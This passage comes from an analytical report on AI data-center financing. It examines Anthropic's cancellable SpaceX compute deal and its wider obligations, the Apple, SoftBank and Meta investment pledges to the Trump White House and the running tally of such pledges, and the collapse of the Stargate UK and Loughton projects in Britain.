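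The December figure is a range because it depends on how the monthly payment divides between the two agreements. Anthropic could leave the first agreement in early April at the earliest, and the second at the end of May. After that, the firm share returns to 8%, but the total is much larger, so leaving would cost Anthropic about two and a half times as much as under the original terms.

Anthropic's $900.9 billion probably includes only the firm part of the SpaceX deal. Cape Fear Advisors put the payments due by September 2027 at about $45.8 billion for longer-term contracts and $4.3 billion for conditional or terminable ones. Subtracting both from the $69.8 billion that Anthropic then expected to pay within the year leaves roughly $20 billion. That is about what SpaceX's computing would cost for the months before Anthropic can leave, while a full twelve months would cost well over $30 billion.

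The 90-day clause also lets SpaceX end the deal, so Anthropic could lose the capacity as quickly as it could give it up. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term, and SpaceX told regulators that it could easily rent the capacity to someone else.

Short contracts are also expensive. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Rijo reports that this was one of the main reasons for its operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. SpaceX earned almost the same amount that quarter, $5.03 billion, from a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Anthropic intends to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as it arrives,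 so it has a good reason to eventually exit the SpaceX contract.

### What securities rules bring out, and what they leave hidden

The public learned the price of the SpaceX deal because Anthropic and SpaceX both went public in 2026. Even so, SEC rules do not require companies to file contracts made in the ordinary course of business, unless an exception applies, such as when the business substantially depends on the contract. When SEC staff asked SpaceX about its Anthropic agreements, its lawyers replied that a deal either party could end in 90 days was "inconsistent with the substantial dependence requirement".

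By the third quarter, SpaceX's largest customer accounted for 34.5% of its revenue. But by the end of October, SpaceX had not named Anthropic in any filing since its June prospectus. Until Anthropic disclosed the amended terms, anyone relying on that prospectus would have thought Anthropic could leave by early November.

Before Anthropic's own filing, outsiders had to work out its obligations from its suppliers' filings. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors found a 20-year lease of about 401 MW in Kentucky in the filings of the developer TeraWulf. It also used four companies' filings to piece together an arrangement in which a separate financing company buys Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic and carries about $35 billion of debt. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt. CoreWeave announced a multi-year deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but did not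 mention it in its SEC filings. The omission alone does not show that the deal is weak, since CoreWeave may have regarded it as ordinary business.

OpenAI has disclosed few of the cancellation terms in its computing contracts. A contract with undisclosed terms might be as hard to leave as Anthropic's with Amazon or as easy to leave as Anthropic's with SpaceX. Outsiders could not tell how easily Anthropic could leave the SpaceX contract during the two weeks when its terms were secret. Zhang estimates that OpenAI has about $665 billion of non-cancelable purchases through 2030, which suggests that it is more heavily committed than Anthropic over that period. But even an accurate total would not show what OpenAI could do if a particular supplier delivered late.

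### If Anthropic's revenue falls short

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its obligations.

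Anthropic can almost certainly pay the $70.7 billion due in the first year, which ends in September 2027. Its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year, and at the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and $14.8 billion of unused credit.

Paying the obligations in the following years depends much more on growth. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year until the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion, against $451.6 billion of obligations. Even before paying staff, it would be $163 billion short, which is more than its cash, investments and unused credit combined. Money from the share sale would help, and some of the conditional contracts might lapse. Flat revenue is also a pessimistic assumption, since quarterly revenue had risen twelvefold in a year, although it rose by fewer dollars in the third quarter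 than in the second.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company planned its computing around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thought possible, so that it could still pay if demand fell short. The rule is sensible, but Anthropic signed most of its current contracts after he described it. At the end of 2025, its purchase commitments and leases that had not yet begun totaled at most about $105 billion, less than an eighth of the present total. Outsiders can't check the growth forecasts that determine whether the newer contracts meet the same standard.

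Suppliers have also agreed to finance some of the bill. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Broadcom may provide up to $42 billion through notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. If Anthropic deferred $10 billion of rent for five years, with interest compounding annually, it would owe about $15.4 billion. The notes would help Anthropic survive a temporary shortfall, but the growing debt would make a lasting one worse. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, so that money might not arrive when Anthropic most needed it.

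The suppliers are also shareholders. According to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), seven of them put $26.0 billion into Anthropic's stock at the listing, and Amazon's convertible notes gave it a claim on shares worth about $152.8 billion at the offer price. Even if Anthropic cannot cancel its contract with Amazon, the two companies can agree to change it. If Anthropic struggled, Amazon might well prefer to let it delay or reduce its payments rather than enforce the contract and damage the value of its own stake.

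If Anthropic went bankrupt, U.S. law would let it reject contracts it had not finished performing. Suppliers could claim damages, but they would usually have to share whatever was left with other unsecured creditors. The law also limits a landlord's claim for future rent on a building to at most three years' worth, however long the lease.

The suppliers with the longest contracts and the fewest alternative customers would probably be hurt most. Google and Amazon could use their data centers for their own models or rent them to someone else, though perhaps at lower prices. Anthropic's chip leases from Broadcom run for five years, but some of its power and data-center arrangements run for 20 and require it to cover fuel costs without a cap. Global Data Center Hub points out that a gas plant built for these sites has no comparable fallback, so its lenders depend on Anthropic's ability to pay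 long after the first chips are obsolete.

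## Pledges to the White House and what companies asked for in return

Anthropic had to itemize its obligations because it was selling shares to the public, but a company that pledges investment to a president does not have to itemize anything. Shortly before or during Donald Trump's second term, Apple, SoftBank and Meta each promised to spend at least $100 billion in the U.S. Apple and SoftBank made similar pledges around his first term, so there is a record of what they counted toward those pledges and what followed.

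### Apple's four pledges

| Announced | Headline figure | Period | Average per year | Annual increase on the previous pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | $350 billion | Five years | $70 billion | |
| April 2021 | $430 billion | Five years | $86 billion | $16 billion |
| February 2025 | $500 billion | Four years | $125 billion | $39 billion |
| August 2025 | $600 billion | Four years | $150 billion | $25 billion |

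The 2018 pledge is the easiest to break down. Apple (2018) expected to spend $55 billion with U.S. suppliers that year, which would come to $275 billion over five years at the same pace. The remaining $75 billion or so included about $38 billion in tax that a new law required Apple to pay on overseas profits. That leaves about $37 billion, or a tenth of the pledge, for buildings, equipment and a fund for American manufacturers. Apple did not say how much of that it would have spent anyway.

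Apple gave less detail about the later totals. Apple (2021) counted data centers, other capital spending, payments to suppliers and dozens of Apple TV+ productions, but gave no amount for each. The $500 billion pledge also included taxes and the salaries of existing employees, according to the BBC's *The reality behind Trump's incredible investment claims*. The Week's *Apple pledges $500B in US spending over 4 years* noted that The Washington Post thought most of the money was normal spending. When Apple (2025) raised the total to $600 billion, it named suppliers and construction sites but again gave no breakdown.

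One way to estimate how much of the spending is new is to treat the 2021 pledge as Apple's normal rate. Gurman (2025) did this for the February pledge in *Apple will add 20,000 U.S. jobs amid threat from Trump tariffs* and found an extra $39 billion a year, which he called a slight acceleration. By the same method, the $600 billion pledge adds $64 billion a year, or $256 billion over four years, which is 43% of the total.

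But Apple's spending would probably have grown without any pledge. The 2021 pledge was 23% larger than the 2018 one. If normal spending had risen by another 23%, it would average about $106 billion a year, or $423 billion over four years. That leaves $77 billion of new spending in the February pledge (15%) and $177 billion in the August one (30%). Even these figures may be too high, because Apple left its ongoing taxes out of the 2018 total, and if it included them in 2025, they account for some of the apparent growth.

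David Vogt, an analyst at the bank UBS, called Apple's $500 billion pledge "completely unrealistic mechanically", Botros (2025) reported in *Trump takes a victory lap on Apple’s $500 billion U.S. investment*. He compared the $125 billion a year it would take with Apple's capital spending of about $10 billion and free cash flow of about $100 billion, most of which goes to buying back shares. Apple could meet much of the pledge without touching that $100 billion, because the pledge includes payments to suppliers and staff, which Apple subtracts before it calculates free cash flow. The objection would be much stronger if Apple had promised $500 billion of new buildings and equipment. Vogt's figures are better evidence of how little of the pledge is capital investment, since four years of capital spending at $10 billion a year would be only 8% of it.

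Apple's record on the earlier pledges is hard to check. In 2021 it reported that it had "significantly outpaced" the 2018 goal over three years and was on track to create the promised 20,000 jobs by 2023, but it did not publish the amount it had spent. A growing company should easily beat a target that consists mostly of its existing spending.

Promises about particular places are easier to check. In 2021 Apple said it would invest over $1 billion in North Carolina, including a new campus, and create at least 3,000 jobs. The state offered a grant of up to $845.8 million over 39 years, according to UNC's *Apple brings far-reaching benefits to state*. By June 2024 Apple had added about 600 jobs around Raleigh but had not started the campus, and it asked to delay the project by up to four years, Carolina Journal reported.

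In November 2025 North Carolina reset the schedule for Apple's grant, so that 2027 counts as the first year. Apple now needs only 126 employees at the project by the end of 2027 and 2,700 by the tenth year, according to AppleInsider. State law allows such a reset only if the company has not received any of the grant. As with Foxconn's tax credits in Wisconsin, the state has had to wait but has not paid for jobs that don't exist.

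Apple has moved faster in Houston, where construction of a factory for its AI servers began in early 2025. The factory produced a test unit that July, and mass production is due in 2026.

### How SoftBank and Meta arrived at their numbers

In December 2016 SoftBank's head, Masayoshi Son, promised President-elect Trump that he would invest $50 billion in the United States and create 50,000 jobs. The money was to come from a $100 billion technology fund that SoftBank had already announced (Griffith, *Four Things to Know About SoftBank’s $50 Billion Promise*, 2016). Later that month Trump announced 8,000 jobs at the phone company Sprint and the satellite company OneWeb. Both companies said these jobs were part of SoftBank's pledge (Fortune, *Sprint, OneWeb Say 8,000 jobs Announced By Trump Are Part of SoftBank*, 2016), so Trump had announced them twice.

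In December 2024, Son made a second pledge, to invest $100 billion and create 100,000 jobs over four years. SoftBank had about $25 billion in cash at the end of September, Mobile World Live reported, though it could also borrow, sell shares it owned or bring in partners. Some of its investments under the first pledge had floundered, according to Fortune (2024).

Five weeks later, Son announced Stargate at the White House. He said that Trump had responded to the $100 billion pledge by telling him to go for $200 billion, and that he had now returned with $500 billion. The Stargate figure therefore seems to replace the December pledge, and adding the two would count SoftBank's money twice.

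Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said at a White House dinner on September 4, 2025, that Meta would invest "at least $600 billion" in the United States through 2028. A microphone then picked up his apology to Trump: "I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with." *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’* (Smith, 2025) reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, later described the $600 billion as the "total envelope" of its U.S. plans, including business operations as well as data centers.

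Zuckerberg explained the remark by saying he had briefed Trump on two forecasts, one through 2028 and one through the end of the decade, and had given the lower one because he did not know which Trump meant (Engadget, 2025). The remark makes it sound as though he let the president choose the number, but his explanation is plausible because the pledge is close to what Meta was already planning. Meta expected capital spending of $66 billion to $72 billion in 2025, up nearly 70% (Tomás, *Meta outlines $600 billion US infrastructure plan by 2028*). If spending had kept rising by the same amount, about $28 billion a year, it would have totaled roughly $445 billion from 2025 through 2028. Operating costs could account for much of the rest of the $600 billion, and Meta later raised its spending forecasts.

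Zuckerberg also had a business reason to spend, unrelated to the White House. He told an interviewer that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly would be the greater risk if very powerful AI arrived early. Meta repeated the $600 billion figure that November in a formal announcement, which Engadget called "light on specifics" in *Meta says it will invest $600 billion in the US*.

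### The White House's running total

The White House publishes a list of investments that companies and foreign governments have announced since Trump returned to office. Trump has consistently claimed about twice the total investment on the list.

| Date | Trump's figure | White House list |
|---|---|---|
| May and June 2025 | More than $12 trillion | $5.3 trillion |
| October 2025 | $17 trillion | $8.8 trillion |
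| December 2025 | $18 trillion to $22 trillion | $9.6 trillion |
| October 2026 | $21 trillion | $11.3 trillion |

The economist Justin Wolfers added up the list to get the October 2026 total, according to Raw Story's *Economist torches Trump's trillion-dollar boast with White House's own receipts* (2026). A CNN fact check carried by KRDO provided the October 2025 figures and also found more than $1 trillion of vague corporate pledges that probably include normal spending. A White House spokesman called such checks "pointless and pedantic nitpicking" and predicted that the commitments would turn into factories.

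The list mixes several kinds of promises. Jacobson and Karmia (2025) examined its ten largest items in *Trump says the US secured at least $18 trillion worth of investments*. India's $500 billion is a target for annual trade, and the United Arab Emirates' $1.4 trillion is nearly three times its annual economic output. Bloomberg Law's *Seeing Fact vs Fiction in Trump Investment Claims* (2025) reported that Bloomberg's economists reviewed all 137 projects then on the list and concluded that $7 trillion could count as real investment pledges.

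More than 80% of the private companies' share was related to AI, and Bloomberg warned that many of the projects overlap. For example, the list includes $500 billion for Stargate and another $500 billion from Nvidia for AI infrastructure, even though Stargate's data centers are among Nvidia's largest customers.

A company can fulfill a pledge with investments it would have made anyway. The BBC found that about a third of the 62 investments listed in June 2025 included plans that at least partly predated Trump's return. Goldman Sachs analysts estimated that the announcements up to mid-May would bring about $134 billion of new investment. The estimate fell to as little as $30 billion after they allowed for projects that might fail or would have happened anyway, and excluded those backed by foreign governments. Both figures are far below the trillions of dollars on the list, though many of the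 largest AI deals came after the estimates.

By December 2026 there was enough official data to test Trump's claim that $22 trillion was being invested "right now". News Made Clear's *Trump says $22 trillion is being invested. How much has been spent?* (2026) found that all private business investment in the United States from January 2025 through September 2026 totaled $7.94 trillion, including what companies would have spent under any president. Many of the pledges run to 2028 or beyond, so not all the money would have arrived yet, but Trump was describing investment already under way.

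Trump links the total to factories, but spending on factory construction fell 21.4% in the first ten months of 2026 from the same months of 2025. The AI pledges are mostly for data centers and their equipment, so this drop is not evidence against those pledges. Foreign direct investment roughly doubled in the first half of 2026, but that figure includes profits that foreign companies keep in their U.S. businesses as well as new projects.

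### What companies asked for and received

Martin Chorzempa, a researcher at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, told the BBC that announcing a large investment can bring a company benefits now "without necessarily being held to" the spending later. But a benefit that follows a pledge may not be a reward for it, because large companies routinely ask governments for benefits anyway. The evidence that a company traded a pledge for a benefit is much stronger when the government names a condition and the company meets it.

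| Date | What companies sought or received | Evidence of an exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's first term | Apple: tariff relief for the iPhone | Suggestive, but Apple had another argument |
| April 2025 | Apple and others: temporary tariff exemption for most electronics | Timing only |
| July 2025 | Data-center developers: faster federal permits | Written condition, but a low one |
| August 2025 | Apple and others: exemption from a planned chip tariff | Trump stated the condition in public |
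| September 2025 | Stargate's New Mexico developers: property-tax exemption | Formal agreement with the county |
| October 2025 | OpenAI: a wider manufacturing tax credit | A request, with no pledge attached |
| November 2025 | OpenAI: a federal guarantee | None; OpenAI withdrew the idea |

Apple received tariff relief in Trump's first term after pledging $350 billion, but its chief executive, Tim Cook, had also argued that a tariff on iPhones would help Samsung, a South Korean competitor. Gurman credits that argument with persuading Trump, who could have accepted it without any pledge. The April 2025 exemption is even weaker evidence that pledges bring tariff relief, because it covered most electronics, not just Apple's.

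The clearest case is from August 6, 2025, when Apple announced its extra $100 billion. That day, with Cook beside him in the Oval Office, Trump said he would put a tariff of about 100% on computer chips and added, "But if you're building in the United States of America, there's no charge" (Fortune, 2025). Quartz reported that he extended the offer to "companies like Apple" that had "committed to build".

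Trump had therefore named both the benefit and what a company had to do to get it, although Apple's release did not say the investment was in exchange for an exemption. The exemption would have value only if the tariff took effect. Because a company could qualify by committing to build, the exemption made announcements more attractive. If a promise is enough to avoid the tariff, companies that don't intend to build have as much reason to make one as companies that do. Wisconsin's contract with Foxconn, by contrast, paid only for jobs and buildings that existed.

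The permitting order set a firmer condition but required much less money. Under *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, which Trump signed in July 2025, a data-center project can qualify for faster treatment if its sponsor "has committed at least $500 million in capital expenditures". At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 13 MW of IT power, less than 2% of what Abilene has. A company building a large AI campus would easily meet this threshold, so it didn't need to pledge hundreds of billions of dollars to qualify.

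States and counties made more explicit bargains. OpenAI and its partners received over 300 proposals for Stargate sites from more than 30 states and chose five sites in September 2025, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank Unveil $500 Bln Stargate AI Data Centers*. The number of proposals gave the companies a strong bargaining position, even in places they wanted only for the land and power, because each local government knew it had many competitors.

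In New Mexico, Doña Ana County approved up to $165 billion of industrial revenue bonds for Project Jupiter that month. The county formally owns the project, which exempts it from property tax, while the developers remain responsible for the debt. In return, the developers agreed to pay the county $360 million over 30 years, or about $12 million a year. The agreement is documented and the county can enforce it, but the payments total only about 0.2% of the headline investment.

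OpenAI's largest known request to the federal government came nine months after it announced Stargate. In an October 27, 2025 letter, it asked the White House science office to support widening the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, which covers chip factories and makers of chip-making equipment. OpenAI wanted the credit to also cover AI data centers, server makers and suppliers of grid equipment such as transformers. The credit was about to rise to 35% of eligible investment. If it had covered everything in a $38 billion data center, taxpayers would have paid up to $13.3 billion.

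The letter shows that OpenAI wanted public money for projects it had already announced. But OpenAI had not made its January pledge conditional on a credit, so the letter is not evidence that Stargate depended on one. The credit might therefore have produced little additional investment, though OpenAI could reasonably argue that lower costs would let it build more projects.

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop", or guarantee, could make it easier to borrow for AI chips. She retracted this within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. The next day Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, although it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled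 out a federal bailout.

The remark still showed that lenders wanted someone with better credit to back OpenAI's projects. Nine months later, Nvidia did so in Ohio. That put the risk on Nvidia's shareholders, who can sell their shares if they dislike it, rather than on taxpayers, who would have had no such choice.

### The case for faster permits and more power

The companies have a good argument that permits and electricity hold them back, whatever they pledge, as Project Jupiter's delays in New Mexico show. A developer that had borrowed $12 billion at 8% interest for the buildings and power equipment of a one-gigawatt site would owe nearly $1 billion in interest for each year of delay, before any rent came in.

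Days before SoftBank's second pledge, Trump promised faster federal permits for construction projects worth more than $1 billion. At the Stargate announcement, he said he would use emergency declarations to help companies generate their own power next to their data centers. Zuckerberg told the same interviewer that the administration was "more forward-leaning on wanting to help build out infrastructure". Companies that needed power would have welcomed these policies from any president, so their support is weak evidence of a bargain.

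The federal government has limited power to help, however. New Mexico blocked Project Jupiter's pipeline route even after it received federal approval. Local governments also control zoning, and state regulators usually decide how much households pay for new power lines. Those officials answer to voters who might get few of the jobs but could pay higher electricity bills.

### After the November 2026 elections

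By late 2026 opposition to data centers had become a national issue. On November 2, the day before the midterm elections, *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'* (Hale, 2026) reported that OpenAI was looking for a more appealing name for them. Democrats then won both houses of Congress on a campaign that supported curbs on construction. Voters also approved dozens of ballot measures to limit AI infrastructure, according to Deutscher. Trump's support for faster building had not protected the companies from local opposition.

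Two days after the vote, OpenAI published a set of promises to the communities around its data centers. It repeated a commitment from January 2026 to pay in full for the electricity and grid upgrades its sites require, so it changed less in response to the election than the timing suggests. It also promised to use less power when demand on the grid is high, and to publish its building plans, noise projections and the number of jobs it expects to create before construction begins.

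The most useful new promise may be "financial assurances" to protect other electricity customers if OpenAI cancels or delays a project. Suppose a utility spends $500 million on power lines for a data center that never opens. Without protection, other customers could have to pay for the lines through their bills. If OpenAI had provided a $400 million guarantee, they would have to cover at most $100 million. The guarantee would also make it more expensive for OpenAI to back out, which would make its announcement more credible. Foxconn's minimum property-tax payments gave Mount Pleasant similar protection.

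OpenAI also pledged to stop using non-disclosure agreements, which some developers ask local officials to sign so that construction details stay secret. It will still seek "narrow protections" for trade secrets, security and "competitively sensitive information". That last category could be broad enough to cover a site's power use and opening date, which are useful to competitors but which residents also need to judge the project.

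For now these pledges are mostly stated intentions, which is also all that backed most of Stargate's $500 billion. OpenAI plans to publish the terms for each site in a "local compact", but residents will be much better protected if those terms are also in contracts that a town or utility can enforce. OpenAI has asked lawmakers to limit non-disclosure agreements and to require developers to cover their electricity costs. Such laws would also bind its competitors, so OpenAI would no longer risk losing sites to a company that promised less. In return, it wants government support, including incentives for AI companies that cut their power use at peak times.

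Other companies have made similar offers. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to cover increases in electricity prices. Google said on the day of OpenAI's announcement that it would pay for the power and grid upgrades for a new $17 billion data center in Wyoming. More than 30 states had competed for Stargate's sites in 2025, but a year later developers were offering to pay more of the costs to win communities' acceptance.

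Companies could respond to restrictions at home by building more abroad, which gives them some leverage over American officials. But foreign governments have their own constraints, and OpenAI has set conditions for resuming its project in Britain. Moving a project overseas would also not free a company from bargaining with Washington, since OpenAI's campus in the United Arab Emirates needs American export licenses for its chips.

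## The United Kingdom: Stargate UK and the Loughton supercomputer

On September 16, 2025, the eve of a state visit by President Trump, the British government announced that American technology companies were committing more than £31 billion to AI and technology in Britain. The UK Government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery* described the money as "injected into the UK today". The package included Stargate UK, a much smaller counterpart to OpenAI's American project, and a supercomputer for Microsoft at Loughton, northeast of London. Both depended on Nscale, a British start-up that builds data centers and rents out AI chips. By the end of October 2026, OpenAI had paused Stargate UK and Microsoft had pulled out of the Loughton project.

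### What the £31 billion contained

The amounts in the government's announcement add up to about £31.4 billion.

| Company | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22 billion | Capital spending and operations, 2025 to 2028 |
| Google | £5 billion | Two years of capital spending, research and engineering |
| CoreWeave | £1.5 billion | Data-center capacity and operations |
| Salesforce | £1.4 billion | Its UK business, through 2030 |
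| AI Pathfinder | Over £1 billion | Computing capacity, starting in Northamptonshire |
| BlackRock | £500 million | Data centers |
| Scale AI | £39 million | A larger European headquarters |

The total seems to pass £31 billion only if it includes AI Pathfinder, which is a British company. Microsoft (2025) said that half of its money, $15 billion, was for capital spending and the other half was for "ongoing operations", including its existing workforce of 6,000. So about £11 billion, more than a third of the package, was largely the cost of running Microsoft's existing British business. Google's £5 billion also covered the work of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and a data center that was just opening, so Google had probably already spent some of it.

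The government gave no amount for Stargate UK or for Nvidia's plan to deploy 120,000 GPUs in Britain. RUSI, a security think tank, put Nvidia's contribution at £11 billion in *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?* Adding that to Microsoft's and Google's pledges would give at least £38 billion, which is more than the government's total of £31 billion, so the government must have left Nvidia's contribution out. Leaving it out was probably correct, because Nscale and other companies would be buying many of those chips out of their own budgets. It also means that the total did not change when OpenAI paused Stargate UK.

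### How OpenAI's option became a promise

In *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, with the potential to reach 31,000 over time. Offtake means buying what a supplier produces, so OpenAI had promised only to consider buying computing on chips that Nscale would install.

British public bodies made this sound much firmer. The regional authority's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs* (Serle, 2025) said on the same day that the first phase "will see OpenAI take up to 8,000 GPUs". Later in the year, the UK Government's *North East AI Growth Zone taskforce launched* said that up to 8,000 would be in place early in 2026. North Tyneside Council's local version, published under the same title, dropped "up to" and said that phase one "will see 8,000 GPUs deployed".

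Stargate UK would have been small even if OpenAI had bought everything it mentioned. Its first phase was 8,000 GPUs, about a sixth of the 50,000 in a single building at Abilene. At Abilene's ratio of power to chips, that phase would have needed about 17 MW, which would have cost roughly $650 million to build and equip at Epoch AI's estimate.

Serle's announcement began by promising that the North East AI Growth Zone would bring in a much larger sum, £30 billion. In the zone, the government offers data-center developers faster planning and help with power. It includes the main Stargate UK site, Cobalt Park, a business park near Newcastle. Only £10 billion of the total came from a named investor, the American firm Blackstone, and it was for a separate data center at Cambois, about 11 miles north of Cobalt Park. The other £20 billion was "potential" investment from unnamed "future partners",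 and none of the £30 billion was identified as OpenAI's. These details support the finding of the Guardian, a British newspaper that investigated the project in 2026 and reported that much of the site's headline value was notional.

Even the £10 billion was less certain than it sounded. Serle described it as "already committed", but James Seppala, chairman of Blackstone Europe, called it "projected investment" in the government's press release that day.

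In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), told Parliament that the potential investment in all five of the country's growth zones totalled £28 billion (Narayan, 2026, *AI Growth Zones*), less than the North East alone was supposed to attract. He did not explain the difference, though leaving out the £20 billion from unnamed partners would account for much of it. A month later, the North East Combined Authority's *AI Growth Zone prospectus* still gave the region's figure as "up to £30 billion".

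### What the Guardian found

The Guardian's reporters visited sites, searched land records and made freedom of information requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026) summarizes their findings.

In March 2026 one of the reporters, Aisha Down, went to Loughton and found a working scaffolding yard, with no sign of construction. Nscale had said that its supercomputer there would be operating by the end of the year. It had also said in September 2025 that it had "confirmed" its British investment by buying the site, but land records still listed another company as the owner.

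The land records are the weaker evidence, because registration in England can lag months behind a sale. The empty site was more worrying, with only nine months to go. Nscale could still have met the date, since some of its British plans involved modular data centers, which arrive partly assembled. The Energy Mag's *Nscale's £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay* reports that by July Nscale had obtained planning permission but had learned that the electricity would not arrive in time.

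The Guardian found a more serious error in the government's own account. A government press release had described a £1.9 billion investment contract with Nscale, but nobody had signed one. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* describes an "intention" by Nscale to invest $2.5 billion in British data centers up to 2028. The amounts are about the same, so the government had probably presented this intention as a contract.

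The Guardian's investigation also found that data centers presented as new CoreWeave sites were space the company had rented in older buildings. CoreWeave may still have spent a great deal on servers for them, but most of that money goes abroad, and renting existing space brings little of the construction work expected from a new data center. In September 2025, CoreWeave pledged £1.5 billion for "capacity and operations", which could include rent, although the pledge also covered a large new data center in Scotland with a local partner, DataVita.

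In July 2026 the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited the main Stargate UK site before announcing the project. No one had applied for planning permission for Stargate UK at Cobalt Park or started building there. This matters less for the first 8,000 GPUs, because Cobalt Park already had data centers and OpenAI, as a company renting computing from Nscale, could leave the inspection to Nscale. Expanding to 31,000 would have been a much larger undertaking, and a company that seriously intended to do so would probably have visited the site.

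### Why the government did not check

DSIT told the Guardian that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". It relied on companies' own reports, including for the £14 billion of private commitments cited in its January 2025 AI strategy. The Guardian called the results "phantom investments".

A government has little reason to check a pledge before publicizing it, because ministers get credit when it is announced and any failure becomes visible only years later, when others may be in office. Keir Starmer promoted Loughton as Britain's largest "sovereign" AI data center while he was prime minister, but he had left office before Microsoft withdrew. The British government even made OpenAI's and Nscale's plans sound firmer than the companies had.

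Before announcing a contract, the government could have checked by phone that it had been signed. There were reasons not to audit every private plan in full, since that would be slow and expensive and the companies were spending their own money. After the pause, Narayan told Parliament that "decisions on investment are a matter for private companies", which is true, but seven months earlier the government had presented the same decisions as an achievement of its own policy. In June 2026 it announced further large pledges at London Tech Week, including from AMD and the cloud company Nebius.

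### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI had planned to explore using the first Stargate UK chips in the first quarter of 2026, but it paused the project on April 9. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), the company said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. Computer Weekly reported that OpenAI's regulatory concerns were mainly about copyright. Britain had not settled whether companies could train AI models on copyrighted work without permission.

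The complaint about electricity has substance, since industrial electricity costs roughly four times as much in Britain as in the United States or the Nordic countries. If a data center pays $240 per megawatt-hour in Britain and would pay $60 in Texas, running one megawatt of equipment all year would cost about $2.1 million in Britain and $0.5 million in Texas. Epoch AI estimates that each megawatt also costs $38 million to build and equip, or $7.6 million a year spread over five years. The total would be about $9.7 million a year in Britain, about 20% more than the $8.1 million in Texas.

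A difference that large is enough to move an ordinary data center abroad. But OpenAI had presented Stargate UK as a service for customers who needed their computing done in Britain, such as public services, banks and national security agencies. Those customers could not use a cheaper site in Texas, so the difference mattered less for them, provided they were willing to pay more.

Copyright is a much weaker reason. The dispute is mainly about training models, but OpenAI planned to use the British chips to run models it had already trained. Unless Britain restricted models trained elsewhere, its copyright rules would have little effect on whether 8,000 GPUs near Newcastle could earn back their cost.

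Narayan told Parliament that neither energy pricing nor regulation had changed since the government announced the growth zone. In November 2025 the government had promised price support and faster grid connections for data centers in such zones. In another answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Capital Investment*, the government attributed the pause to a "wider recalibration" of Stargate around the world. That explanation suited the government, but it fits the timing better than OpenAI's does, because OpenAI had cut its global computing target in February and was trying to control its spending before a stock market listing.

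### How far the pause was lobbying

OpenAI had little to lose by pausing, because it had never agreed to buy anything. A pause also gave it more influence over ministers than a cancellation would have, since they could still hope to win the project back. OpenAI named energy costs and regulation as its conditions, which told ministers what they would have to change.

Opposition politicians quickly took up OpenAI's complaints. Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment* quotes the Liberal Democrat Victoria Collins, who called the pause a "wake-up call" and urged ministers to deal with energy prices. The Conservative Ben Spencer cited high energy costs and regulatory uncertainty. Clive Lewis, a member of the governing Labour Party, instead accused the government of putting announcements ahead of delivery.

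Soon after the September announcements, RUSI warned that courting American technology companies could weaken Britain's power to regulate them. The pause is a mild example of how that could happen, since a government that has promoted a project as proof of its success will be embarrassed to lose it over a copyright law. But there is no clear sign that OpenAI gained anything from the pause, and the government had already announced its energy support. In June, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called energy prices "a critical factor" in the cost of AI infrastructure but only one of several.

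OpenAI could also fairly reply that it had promised to explore the project, and that exploring sometimes leads to deciding not to proceed. It was still expanding its London office. OpenAI probably paused mainly to save money, then used the pause to press for policies it already wanted. The case that cost-cutting was the main motive would be much stronger if Britain settled its copyright rules and lowered energy prices for data centers and OpenAI still did not return.

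### Microsoft leaves Loughton

Loughton could not get enough electricity, which was a more basic problem than the price. Nscale planned to start with 50 MW of computing and expand to 90 MW, with 23,040 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, according to *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026). Grid officials told Nscale not to expect a power supply until the 2030s, at least three years after the planned opening. Long waits are common in Britain. Clinton Hasell, an industry witness, told a UK parliamentary committee that developers were waiting up to 15 years for firm grid connection offers.

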